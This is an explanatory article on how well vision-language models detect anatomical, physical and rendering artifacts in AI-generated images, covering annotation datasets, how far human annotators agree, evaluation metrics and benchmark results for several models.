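# Whether vision-language models can detect anatomical, physical and rendering artifacts in generated images

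## What is an artifact, and what does it take to detect one?

Text-to-image generators, such as Midjourney, Google's Imagen, OpenAI's GPT Image and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models, turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Their pictures often pass for photographs, but they can contain defects such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that points towards the sun. Such a defect is called an artifact, meaning something visible in a generated image that the prompt did not ask for and that could not occur, or would look wrong, in a real scene.

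People spot many artifacts at a glance, but they cannot look through millions of images. Developers therefore use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. A VLM judge scores, compares or filters images, and some developers train new generators on its scores. These uses depend on the judge detecting the defects that a person would notice.

### Kinds of artifact

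Anatomical artifacts are the most familiar kind. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura et al., 2025) includes a generated group picture in which one woman's neck is far too long.

Physical artifacts break the rules of light, reflection, support or perspective. Kamali and colleagues include one picture whose shadows fall in inconsistent directions, and another of a woman at a mirror whose reflection does not match the direction of her face. *TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of failed support, in which cats seem to be stuck inside shoes or to rest on them in a way no cat could. An error of perspective would be a straight corridor whose floor and ceiling lines run towards different vanishing points.

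Objects can have structural errors too. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a BMW Isetta, a very small car, with its rear-view mirror missing or not properly attached. Text artifacts are letters that form no words, such as those on a woman's shirt in one of the pictures from Kamali and colleagues. The right part can also be in the right place but badly drawn, which one can call a rendering artifact. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well VLMs understand artifacts, includes warped shapes, smeared details and hands that have collapsed into a lump in this group.

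Researchers differ on what counts as an artifact. Kamali and colleagues also include waxy skin and socially unlikely scenes, such as a selfie with a bear. The bear selfie could happen, so it falls outside the definition above; waxy skin is a borderline case. Fu and colleagues treat flattened colour and simplified texture as style rather than defects, but they count a hand that passes through the cup it is holding as a defect even in a cartoon. Zhang and colleagues count only "salient" artifacts, defects that are prominent to a human viewer and that one can point to and describe in words. Because some people do have four fingers on a hand, they instruct the VLM not to excuse an obvious abnormality merely because a rare real case could look like that.

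### Three tasks that are easy to confuse with it

Detecting artifacts is a different task from telling a generated image from a photograph, because a generated image may have no visible defect and software can recognise it by other means. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators outline the visible artifacts in about 3,000 generated images, and used the collection to examine seven existing detectors of generated images. The detectors were not consistently more accurate on images with visible artifacts than on images without any. One detector, FatFormer, responded mainly to smooth background regions.

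Artifacts affect how well people can tell generated images from photographs, but people still make many mistakes. Visitors to a website that Kamali and colleagues ran in 2024 correctly identified generated images 76% of the time and photographs 74% of the time, on a set the researchers had picked for realism. A judge that treats "looks generated" as "has an artifact" would flag every output of every generator, so it couldn't help someone choose between two generators. Zhang and colleagues therefore tell the VLM not to answer yes just because an image looks AI-generated.

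Checking an image against its prompt is also different from detecting artifacts, since a picture can show everything the prompt asked for and still be impossible. Fu and colleagues use the cats and shoes to show that such an image can score high for matching its prompt. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate images separately for prompt relevance, aesthetic quality, coherence and artifacts, on scales from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best. When the task was to edit a picture according to an instruction, many of the edits made by the model FLUX.1 Kontext were fairly clean but showed the wrong thing. The model scored 0.76 for artifacts but only 0.52 for prompt relevance.

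Aesthetic quality and freedom from artifacts can also differ, though less dramatically. In the same study, the generators GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image tied at 0.92 for aesthetic quality on text-to-image prompts, but GPT-Image-1 did better on artifacts, scoring 0.92 to Qwen-Image's 0.85. Widely used preference scores such as ImageReward blur the distinction further. They are based on people's overall choices between images, so a defect affects the score only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

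### How a VLM reaches a verdict, and how to read it

Most VLMs answer a question about an image in the same few steps. They first split the image into a grid of small square patches. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, turns the patches into lists of numbers that summarise what each patch contains and how it relates to the rest. Another network, usually a small one, converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the image and the question as one sequence and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Because the language model receives the encoder's summary instead of the pixels, it has no access to details that the summary omits.

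The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is to ask for a yes or a no. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the image contains at least one salient artifact and require a one-word answer. This is easy to score, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving the opposite answer.

A numerical score carries more information, but it can rank images roughly correctly and still be too high or too low overall. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate images on the same four criteria as their human raters. Its artifact ratings averaged 0.06 higher than people's, so it was somewhat too lenient, but it put pairs of images in the same order as people about as often as people agreed with one another (0.75 against 0.76).

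One can also build the number out of many small questions. Fu and colleagues have a VLM check an image for 18 types of violation and sort whatever it finds into major violations, which affect something central to the picture, and minor ones. The score is then

S = exp(−λ(M + αm)),

where M and m are the numbers of major and minor violations, λ sets how harsh the penalty is, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a minor violation counts. An image with no violations scores 1. If λ and α were both 0.5, one minor violation would bring the score down to 0.78, one major violation to 0.61, and two major ones to 0.37. The first defect costs the most, on the reasoning that a single conspicuous error can already make a picture unusable.

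The remaining method uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no" instead of its written answer. VQAScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, works this way. Suppose a VLM gives "yes, there is an artifact" a probability of 0.40 for a picture with a mangled hand and 0.10 for the same picture with a sound one. Its written answer would be "no" both times, but a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.50 would classify both pictures correctly. Choosing that threshold requires images whose condition is already known, and some commercial VLMs don't make the probabilities available.

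### Measuring the judge

In a hypothetical set of 100 generated images, 67 have an artifact and 33 do not. A judge flags 47 of the 67 and wrongly flags 6 of the 33.

- Recall is the share of images with an artifact that the judge flags: 47 out of 67, or 0.70.
- Specificity is the share of images without an artifact that the judge passes: 27 out of 33, or 0.82.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that do have an artifact: 47 out of 53, or 0.89.
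- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.78.
- Youden's J is recall plus specificity minus one, here 0.52.

A judge that answers "artifact" for every image finds all 67 defective images, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.67 because 67 of the 100 images have an artifact. Its F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67, or about 0.80, which is higher than the F1 of the previous judge, whose answers depended on the image.

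| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags 47 of 67 and 6 of 33 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Always answers "artifact" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Never answers "artifact" | 0.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F1 does not count sound images that a judge correctly passes. If p is the share of images with an artifact, the always-yes judge gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half the images are defective and 0.95 when nine in ten are. An F1 score therefore means little unless p is known. By contrast, J is zero for any judge that flags a fixed share q of images regardless of their content, because its recall is q and its specificity is 1 − q.

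This happens with real judges. Wang and colleagues trained a VLM to find artifacts, then retrained it without a step that balanced the types of image in each training batch. The unbalanced version flagged nearly everything, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.53. The full version had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.78, yet the two F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.69 for the unbalanced version and 0.70 for the full one. The published figures do not include specificity, but about half the images in the whole dataset have artifacts. If the same is true of the test images, J is roughly 0.12 for the unbalanced version and 0.45 for the full one.

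A two-alternative test avoids the yes-saying habit by showing a correct and a defective image together and asking which is correct. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the left-hand image scores 50%, the same as guessing. Each of the 67 defective images in the example would need a correct counterpart, and a judge that picked the correct image in 60 of the 67 pairs would score 90%. Good pairs take some work to make. Zhang and colleagues produced 119 by repainting one body region of a generated image until it came out malformed and leaving the rest unchanged, although they showed the VLMs one image at a time. A high score on pairs also does not guarantee useful verdicts on single images. The VLM with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 could rank that pair correctly and still answer "no" to both images.

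None of these measures tests grounding, meaning whether the judge ties its claim to the right place in the image. For an image of two hands holding a banana, Zhang and colleagues found that several VLMs correctly reported an artifact but pointed to the wrong part of the picture. Those answers all count as correct when recall is calculated.

### How common artifacts are in 2026

Obvious errors have become rarer. Wang and colleagues had people label about 340,000 images, mostly from 2024 generators, and the share with an artifact ranged from 37% for FLUX.1-dev to 60% for Stable Diffusion 3. Rebules (2026) reports in *Best AI Image Models 2026* that by the summer of 2026 broken anatomy and gibberish text were becoming less common in the top models. Rebules was writing for Everypixel, which sells access to such models and so has an interest in the answer. In Everypixel's blind comparison, professionals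 who had to pick the more plausible photograph chose the real one over GPT Image 2's picture only 51.7% of the time. Vargas (2026), in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, had a similar impression after a hands-on test of three consumer generators, and found the new flaws harder to dismiss as funny.

Local defects remain, especially in difficult scenes. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX prompts with several interacting people or objects, and analysed the defects that 23 viewers found in the 600 resulting images. Most viewers saw no defect in 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people and hands. These results overstate the problem for everyday use, because the prompts were deliberately complicated and viewers could also mark a picture down for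 looking computer-generated. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found that photographs and artworks were largely free of distortions, which were concentrated in text-heavy images such as screenshots. Zhang and colleagues still found clear local irregularities in an otherwise plausible picture from ChatGPT Image 2. They selected 356 images with a salient artifact from about 13,000, but these numbers don't show how common artifacts are, because they kept only simple photorealistic pictures in which a single defect stood out.

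Nobody has yet published a solid artifact rate for ordinary prompts on the newest generators. If the rate is low, a larger share of the images a judge flags will be sound. If only 50 of 1,000 images had an artifact, the judge from the example would have the same recall, specificity and J, but it would flag about 35 defective images and 173 sound ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

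## How do people mark artifacts, and how far do they agree?

Recall, specificity and the other measures compare a judge's answers with labels from people who looked at the images. Depending on the collection, these people clicked on the defect, drew a box or an outline around it, or only ticked a category for the whole image. They also used different definitions and often disagreed.

### From clicks to a heatmap: RichHF-18K

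RichHF-18K is a collection of human feedback on about 18,000 generated images. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) took the images from Pick-a-Pic, an earlier dataset built from a web application where users picked the better of two generated images. Most of the images come from variants of Stable Diffusion, a family of open generators. Liang and colleagues used a VLM called PaLI to label whether each image was photorealistic and whether it mainly showed a human, an animal, an object, an indoor scene or an outdoor scene. They then chose mostly photorealistic images with a mix of subjects.

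They trained 27 annotators with a written guide and several examples of each kind of defect. The guide covers distorted, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects, garbled text, nonsensical content and excessive blur, with a catch-all for anything else. Most of these count only if the prompt did not ask for them. For each image, an annotator works through four steps:

1. Examine the image and read the prompt.
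2. Click on every spot that looks implausible and, with a second kind of mark, on spots that do not match the prompt. Each click stands for a disk whose radius is one-twentieth of the image height, so a few clicks can cover a mangled hand.
3. Click on the words of the prompt that the image omits or misrepresents.
4. Score the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

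Liang and colleagues had annotators click on artifacts rather than draw boxes because clicking is much faster. Three people annotated each image, and the annotation took about 3,000 hours in total, or a little over three minutes per person per image.

The three annotators' clicks are then averaged into one heatmap. Each annotator's map is 1 inside the disks and 0 elsewhere, so a pixel that all three covered gets 1, a pixel that two covered gets 0.67, and a pixel that only one covered gets 0.33. The scores are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1 and also averaged, so plausibility scores of 2, 3 and 3 become 0.42. Each word of the prompt gets the label that the majority of annotators gave it.

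Nobody resolves disagreements between annotators. The heatmap shows them as intermediate values, but a value of 0.33 could mean either that one annotator noticed an artifact the others missed or that one annotator made a mistake. The average score hides them, since scores of 1, 3 and 5 give the same result as three 3s.

All three annotators gave the same score on a five-point scale about 25% of the time, and their scores were within one point of each other about 85% of the time. Random scoring would give 4% and 23%, or somewhat more if the annotators avoided the ends of the scale. So they were clearly responding to something in the images, but in about 15% of cases two of them were at least two points apart.

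A different weakness of the clicks is that one from any of three annotators is enough to mark an image. At least one person found something wrong with 93% of the test images (only 69 of 995 had an empty implausibility map). Generators were worse in 2023, but this rule also inflates the figure. If each annotator wrongly clicked on one in five flawless images, independently of the others, about half of all flawless images would be marked. Liang and colleagues noticed their annotators marking faces and hands more than necessary. They kept sending feedback to make people less nitpicky, and they consider the remaining problem minor.

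Cheaper preference data would not have replaced the plausibility scores. PickScore, a model that other researchers trained to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, had almost no correlation with those scores (0.01), although a correlation across different prompts is a hard test for a model meant to compare images from the same prompt.

### Boxes, image labels and outlines

A click shows where a defect is but not what it is. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) had annotators draw labelled boxes instead, and only for errors in human bodies. Their Human Artifact Dataset separates badly drawn parts from wrong anatomy. For a badly drawn part, the annotator puts a box around the face, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot. For a missing or extra part, the box goes around the whole person, because it is hard to say exactly where a missing leg should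 be. The annotator also has to judge whether something in the scene could reasonably hide a part, in which case it does not count as missing.

About 89% of the 84,852 labels in the dataset concern badly drawn parts. In the validation images, hands account for 65% of those.

AbHuman, from *HumanRefiner* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), also uses boxes, for seven regions of the body. Its annotators boxed normal body parts as well as abnormal ones. This is useful because if only abnormal parts were boxed, an image without a box could mean that the annotator had checked the hands and approved them, or had never looked. All of the images come from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) later combined five collections to compare artifact detectors, and counted about 56,000 AbHuman images that show people.

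To cover more images, MagicData340K mostly leaves out where the artifacts are. Wang and colleagues, the MagicMirror team, objected that the dots in RichHF-18K do not distinguish a bad hand from a bad letter, and that the older generators behind it drew few correct hands, so a detector has little chance to learn what a correct one looks like. Their annotators first marked each image as normal or not, then chose one or more categories, such as human anatomy, and for critical areas a narrower label such as "hand structure deformity". Human anatomy was the most common category, at about 62% of images with an artifact. Faulty interaction between elements, which mostly means things that overlap or merge wrongly, came second at 36%. For only a subset of images, annotators also described in words where the defect was and what was wrong.

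The most detailed marks are in X-AIGD, a collection by Xiao and colleagues. They wrote or collected a caption for each of 4,000 real images and gave the captions to 13 generators. Twelve trained annotators then outlined every artifact they could find in a subset of the generated images and sorted them into seven categories: textures, edges and shapes, symbols, colour, semantics (mainly wrong structure), common sense and physics.

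The annotators worked in sequence. The first outlined the artifacts they saw, and the second and third each added any that had been missed. Nobody removed an outline they disagreed with. This catches more artifacts than a single pass, but it also keeps every false alarm, and it does not show whether three people working alone would have marked the same things. Xiao and colleagues therefore had three other people rate a sample of the outlines as clear, ambiguous or not an artifact. Most received high ratings, and a small share were controversial.

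More than half of the 18,202 outlines concern edges and shapes. Only 299, or 1.6%, concern physics, so at most about one image in ten has a marked physical error. The labels can't show whether the generators seldom make such errors or people seldom see them.

Xiao and colleagues also used the outlines to test the detectors of generated images discussed earlier more directly. They computed which parts of each image a detector's classification depended on and compared those regions with the outlines. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The most accurate of the seven detectors, DRCT-ConvB, had an accuracy of about 82.5%, averaged over real and generated images, but its regions overlapped with people's outlines by only 9%. The overlap was less than 6% for the other six, so these detectors evidently rely on traces that people do not see.

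| Collection | What annotators produce | Images | Generators | How common artifacts are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RichHF-18K | Clicks, four scores, wrong words in the prompt | About 18,000 | Mostly Stable Diffusion variants | 93% of test images have a mark |
| Human Artifact Dataset | Boxes around body errors | 37,554 | SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, Midjourney | 70% of validation images |
| AbHuman | Boxes around sound and abnormal body parts | About 56,000 with people | SDXL | 70% |
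| MagicData340K | Categories for the whole image | 343,269 | FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1-schnell, Kolors 1.0, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, Midjourney v6.1, one in-house model | About half; 37% to 60% by generator |
| X-AIGD | Outlines in seven categories | About 3,000 | 13, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Five or six outlines per image |

The rates in the last column depend on the prompts and on what annotators were looking for, so they can't be read as a record of progress. When Burgess and colleagues kept only the MagicData340K images that show people and counted only errors in human anatomy, the artifact rate rose from about half to two-thirds.

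Counting marks can be a misleading way to compare image quality between models. In X-AIGD, FLUX.1-dev has about 4.9 outlines per selected image and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 4.4, though few people would say that Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is two years older, produces better images. Annotators discarded images of very low quality, which probably helped the older model. The count also gives an outline around a slightly bent railing the same weight as one around a ruined face.

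### What ordinary viewers notice

Most people who see a generated image don't have the instructions that annotators get, or the patience to study it for minutes. Kamali and colleagues' public website gives a better idea of what these viewers notice. During 2024, 50,444 people used it to judge whether images were real or generated, giving 749,828 answers. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 generated images, which the researchers picked from more than 3,000 they had made with Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

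Kamali and colleagues sort the telltale signs into five groups. Two are the anatomical and physical errors described earlier. The other three are stylistic signs, such as waxy skin or an overly cinematic look; functional errors, which include garbled text, objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings, and objects used in a way nobody would use them; and sociocultural errors, which are scenes unlikely in the culture or period shown.

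The researchers examined the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of viewers had identified as generated. They found functional errors in 59% of them, anatomical errors in 51%, stylistic errors in 39% and physical errors in only 9%. By contrast, when viewers commented on why an image looked generated, 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional errors. The comparison is rough because a language model, GPT-3.5, sorted the comments, which were not limited to the 218 images. But it is consistent with RichHF-18K, where annotators also focused on faces and hands.

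People recognised generated images more often when they had longer to look. After a participant's first five images, the website randomly chose whether to show the next one for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or with no time limit. Viewers recognised generated images 72% of the time after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, but did not improve after that. The share of generated images on which viewers did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty.

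The extra time helped most with functional errors. Accuracy on images with these errors rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited viewing time, compared with 11 points for anatomical and stylistic errors. One picture shows a tennis player with a lopsided racket, slack strings and a shirt pattern that breaks up. Only 54% of viewers recognised it as generated, while 84% recognised a picture of three students with malformed fingers.

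The effect of scene complexity is less clear than Kamali and colleagues suggest. They conclude that more complex scenes are easier to identify as generated because more can go wrong in them. But average accuracy on generated images was 72.7% for portraits, 77.2% for full-length pictures of one person, 76.2% for posed groups and 73.4% for candid groups, so the most complex scenes were barely easier than portraits. There is stronger support for their conclusion in the hardest tenth of images, which included 16% of portraits but only 3% of posed groups. A portrait usually has a blurred background and a standard pose, and often no hands, so there are fewer places for errors.

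All these figures measure artifact detection only indirectly, since someone can notice a strange hand and still answer "real", or answer "generated" because the lighting looks too attractive. Newcomers to the website called 63% of images fake, although this tendency faded after a few images. The researchers also excluded every image that more than 90% of viewers classified correctly. This removed 68 generated images, presumably including those with the most obvious defects.

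Still, the timing results matter for labels, because an annotator who spends three minutes on an image may well mark flaws in the racket's strings that most people scrolling past will never see. A company checking a product photograph for a billboard would want to know about those flaws. For a picture in a social media feed, what people notice in one second might be a more suitable standard.

### How far annotators agree

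Time and attention explain part of why people differ, but they still differ when they answer the same question about the same images. Burgess and colleagues hired ten people to judge whether each of 600 images showed a defective hand. The images came in equal numbers from MagicData340K, the Human Artifact Dataset and AbHuman.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images on which two people give the same answer. It can be misleading, because two people who both say "no defect" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they never look. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

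κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each flag 50 of 100 images and agree on 82. By chance they would agree on 50, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. If they each flagged only 10, they would agree on 82 by chance, so the same 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.

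The correction can be large. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful generated images, two annotators agreed on 96% of the labels, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was only 0.56 because one answer was much more common than the other. Alpha can also handle more than two annotators and graded scores.

In the hand study, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.639, which is near the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on a common rule of thumb. If each person had flagged half of the 600 images, any two would have disagreed on about 108 of them. People reached only this level of agreement even though the question was yes-or-no and concerned hands, the part of the picture they look at most readily.

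Burgess and colleagues also scored the majority vote of the ten people against the original labels, as they would score a judge. Its precision was 0.809, its F1 was 0.701, and its recall was 0.618, which means the panel missed 38% of the images that the original annotators had labelled as defective. We can calculate from these figures that the panel flagged about 24% fewer images than the original annotators did. That looks like a difference in strictness, but strictness can't explain all of the disagreement, because about a fifth of the images the panel flagged had not been labelled as defective.

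The panel's members seem to have agreed with each other better than with the datasets. If half of the 600 images carried a hand-defect label, the kappa between the panel's majority and the labels would be about 0.47, and it would stay below 0.64 for any share above roughly 20%. A majority vote should cancel much of the random error of individuals, so it should do better than a single person. The most likely explanation is that the projects that produced the labels had a different idea of what counts as a defective hand.

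Burgess and colleagues published twelve images on which the panel split five to five, and these show what people disagree about. In several, the hand is tiny, blurred or partly hidden. More pixels would help with some of those. The Human Artifact Dataset stores its images at a resolution of only 512, which Burgess and colleagues consider too low for small details. Other cases depend on which errors the rules cover. One image shows a robot with deformed hands, but the question was about human hands. In another, the hand is in an odd position relative to the body, which is arguably a different error. A third shows a hand that is slightly too big. More pixels wouldn't settle that case, because people differ on how large a hand can be before it counts as an artifact.

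Part of the disagreement comes from how annotators are asked to judge an image. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six professionals judge images from three recent generators in two ways. When the professionals rated realism and freedom from artifacts from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.39, and the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on 62% of the images. When they painted over the defects with a brush instead, alpha rose to 0.82.

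This is a big improvement, but smaller than it looks, because Eldesokey and colleagues compared only the share of pixels each annotator painted. If one annotator paints the left hand and another paints a right hand of the same size, they count as agreeing perfectly. The experiment shows that people agree on how much of an image is wrong, but it doesn't show whether they agree on which part.

The same idea can be tested more cleanly on text, because the correct answer is known. Alpha was 0.63 when annotators gave one yes or no for all the text in an image, 0.81 when they gave a rating, and 0.89 when they checked each word.

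The 62% is much higher than the figure for RichHF-18K, where only about 15% of cases had a gap of two points or more. This may be partly because six people are more likely than three to include someone with an extreme opinion. The RichHF-18K annotators also clicked on the defects before scoring, and their images were older, with defects that were probably more obvious.

### Treating labels as the truth

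These disagreements limit how finely one can rank judges. Suppose a test set is half defective and half sound, and one label in ten is wrong in each half. A perfect judge would score 0.90 on both recall and specificity, for a Youden's J of 0.80. With labels like these, a lead of two or three points may only mean that the leading judge shares more of the annotators' habits. But label errors on this scale could not explain why a judge misses most of what annotators marked.

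Scores above the human level also need careful interpretation. Across the five collections of human images, the best version of Burgess and colleagues' VLM-based system reached an F1 of 0.82, well above their panel's 0.70. But the two figures cover different images and body parts, and the researchers had tuned the system on up to 5,000 labelled examples, from which it could learn how each dataset defines a defect. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of whether images match prompts that contain a negation, includes a warning about a similar comparison. A model can agree with the majority of three annotators more closely than one annotator agrees with the other two, and still be no more reliable than a person, because a majority of three is more stable than a majority of two.

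Missing marks are less reliable than marks. If three people each click on a hand, they have probably seen something, but an unmarked area may just be one that nobody examined. X-AIGD has second and third passes because first passes miss artifacts. When a judge flags something the annotators did not, it is worth rechecking the image before calling it a false alarm.

Creating the defect on purpose can make labels more reliable. Zhang and colleagues repainted body regions to make their image pairs and showed annotators the original next to the altered version, so the annotators knew where to look and what had changed. But a defect made this way may differ from those that generators produce unprompted. For ordinary generated images, it is better to keep every annotator's answer and report a judge's results separately for the images on which people agreed and those on which they split, because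 a judge that fails on the first group is missing what nearly everyone can see.

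## Do vision-language models notice malformed hands, bodies and objects?

SALART-VQA, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether VLMs notice defects that nearly everyone can see. The researchers kept an item only if all three reviewers agreed that the defect was obvious and the answers were clear. They tested 20 VLMs, including versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. The most sensitive model noticed something wrong in almost every defective image, but it also reported defects in half of the ordinary photographs. Most of the other models missed most of the defects.

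### The images and the questions

The 950 images fall into four sets:

- 356 generated images with an artifact, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein. The prompts describe ordinary scenes, but many involve situations in which generators often make mistakes, such as a horse turning through a narrow gate that hides part of its body.
- 356 photographs of similar scenes from COCO, a widely used image collection.
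- 119 generated images in which the researchers repainted a hand, a foot or part of a face until it came out malformed. Their prompts never asked for an error.
- The 119 originals of the repainted images.

A model answers up to four questions about each image:

1. Does the image contain at least one salient artifact?
2. Which of four parts of the picture contains it?
3. Which of four coloured boxes drawn on the picture contains it?
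4. Which of four descriptions of a defect is correct?

The last three questions also offer "none of these". Their options match across questions, so if option D is a man's left hand, box D surrounds that hand and description D is about it. The model receives each question separately, without its earlier answers.

For a photograph, the correct answers are "no" followed by "none of these" three times. The 119 originals have only the last three questions, because a generated image can have a small flaw that makes the yes-or-no question hard to score. There are 3,681 questions in total. Random guessing would get all four right on 0.4% of images.

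The banana picture mentioned earlier shows why one question isn't enough. It shows a man holding a banana, with an extra finger on his left hand. The wrong options describe plausible flaws in his eyes, his right hand and the banana, such as the banana being unnaturally smooth. When Zhang and colleagues asked several VLMs to describe any artifact in their own words, none reported the extra finger. One described a problem with the stem end of the banana, another described the man's right hand as mangled, and a third chose the correct hand but cited the shape of its fingertips.

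Three people who took the same test scored at least 99% on every set of images, partly because reviewers had already removed images that people might disagree about. In the hand study described earlier, where the images weren't filtered this way, a panel of ten people missed 38% of the images that the original annotators had labelled defective. So the human scores show that the test questions have clear answers, but not that people are this reliable on ordinary generated images. The filtering also makes it hard to blame the models' errors on ambiguous labels.

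### Detecting an artifact

The first three numeric columns come from the yes-or-no question. The last column gives the share of defective images on which a judge answered all four questions correctly.

| Judge | Recall on artifact images | Specificity on photographs | Youden's J | All four correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 0.77 | 32.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 0.55 | 33.3% |
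| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 0.50 | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 0.48 | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 0.30 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 0.05 | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.4% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.2% |
| Human raters | 100% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 3 of the 475 images with an artifact, but it flagged 177 of the 356 photographs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged no photographs but missed 249 of the images with an artifact. Their J values are almost equal, so which model is more useful depends on what happens to flagged images. Gemini's false alarms only add review time if a person checks each flagged image, but if software deletes flagged images automatically, a model without false alarms is more useful.

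Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has the best J, although it is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Likewise, in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, the version with 30 billion parameters had a higher recall than the one with 235 billion. Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised recall at every size, by at most about six percentage points. For the 30-billion version it also caused more false alarms, so J fell from 0.16 to 0.12.

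Sixteen of the 20 models had a recall below 50%, which Zhang and colleagues call below chance. That is true of recall alone, but a coin toss would also flag half of the photographs. GPT-5.4 flagged only 22 images, all of which had an artifact, so its answers depended slightly on the defect. The models are strongly biased toward answering no, but none had a J meaningfully below zero, and 11 had a J below 0.05.

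Some models evidently notice more than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model in the table, flagged only 20.6% of the defective images but chose the correct description for 51.6%. We calculate that it chose correctly for about 47% of the images it had failed to flag, where guessing would give 20%. One explanation is that the model detects the defect but needs stronger evidence before it says yes. Another is that the options help by indicating where to look. Both may be true, and in either case the low recall understates what the model can see.

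### Identifying the right defect

The most sensitive models have more trouble describing and locating a defect than detecting that there is one. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four questions correctly on 53.3% of the defective images. It chose the wrong description for 18.9%, and the right description but the wrong part or box for 27.2%. It failed to flag the remaining 0.6%.

A wrong box may not matter to someone who only wants to discard bad images. By that standard Gemini did well, since it answered yes and identified the defect on about 80% of the images. But if software repairs the flagged region, a wrong location will make it repaint a normal hand and leave the malformed one.

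Some of the location errors may also come from models that saw the defect but mixed up left and right. The instructions tell the model to identify a person by their position in the picture but to name body parts from that person's own point of view, so "the right hand of the person on the left" may appear on either side of that person. The instructions explain this rule at length, with several examples, which suggests it is easy to get wrong.

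Flash Lite's lead also looks less impressive by this measure. It flagged a defect but chose the wrong description on 32.4% of the defective images, nearly two-fifths of those it flagged. Its J of 0.77 counts all of these answers as correct.

The results differ by type of defect, and the pattern varies between models. For four types, Zhang and colleagues give the share of images with all four answers correct. Their percentages are consistent with groups of 143, 125, 59 and 39 images. The other 109 images either have the wrong number of small parts, such as fingers or teeth, or fit no type. The last column is calculated from the totals.

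| Model | Large-scale anatomy | Wrongly joined or separated parts | One badly drawn part | Implausible scene | Wrong counts and unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 62% | 42% | 64% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35% | 34% | 25% | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20% | 46% | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 13% | 14% | 5% | 41% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
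| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Flash Lite did worse on large-scale anatomy errors, such as a third leg or a missing arm, than on any other type, even though they take up so much of the picture. Badly drawn parts, such as a hand that has collapsed into a lump, were the hardest type for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the easiest for Claude. Extra fingers, the best-known artifact, don't seem especially easy to detect, although the last column mixes them with other cases.

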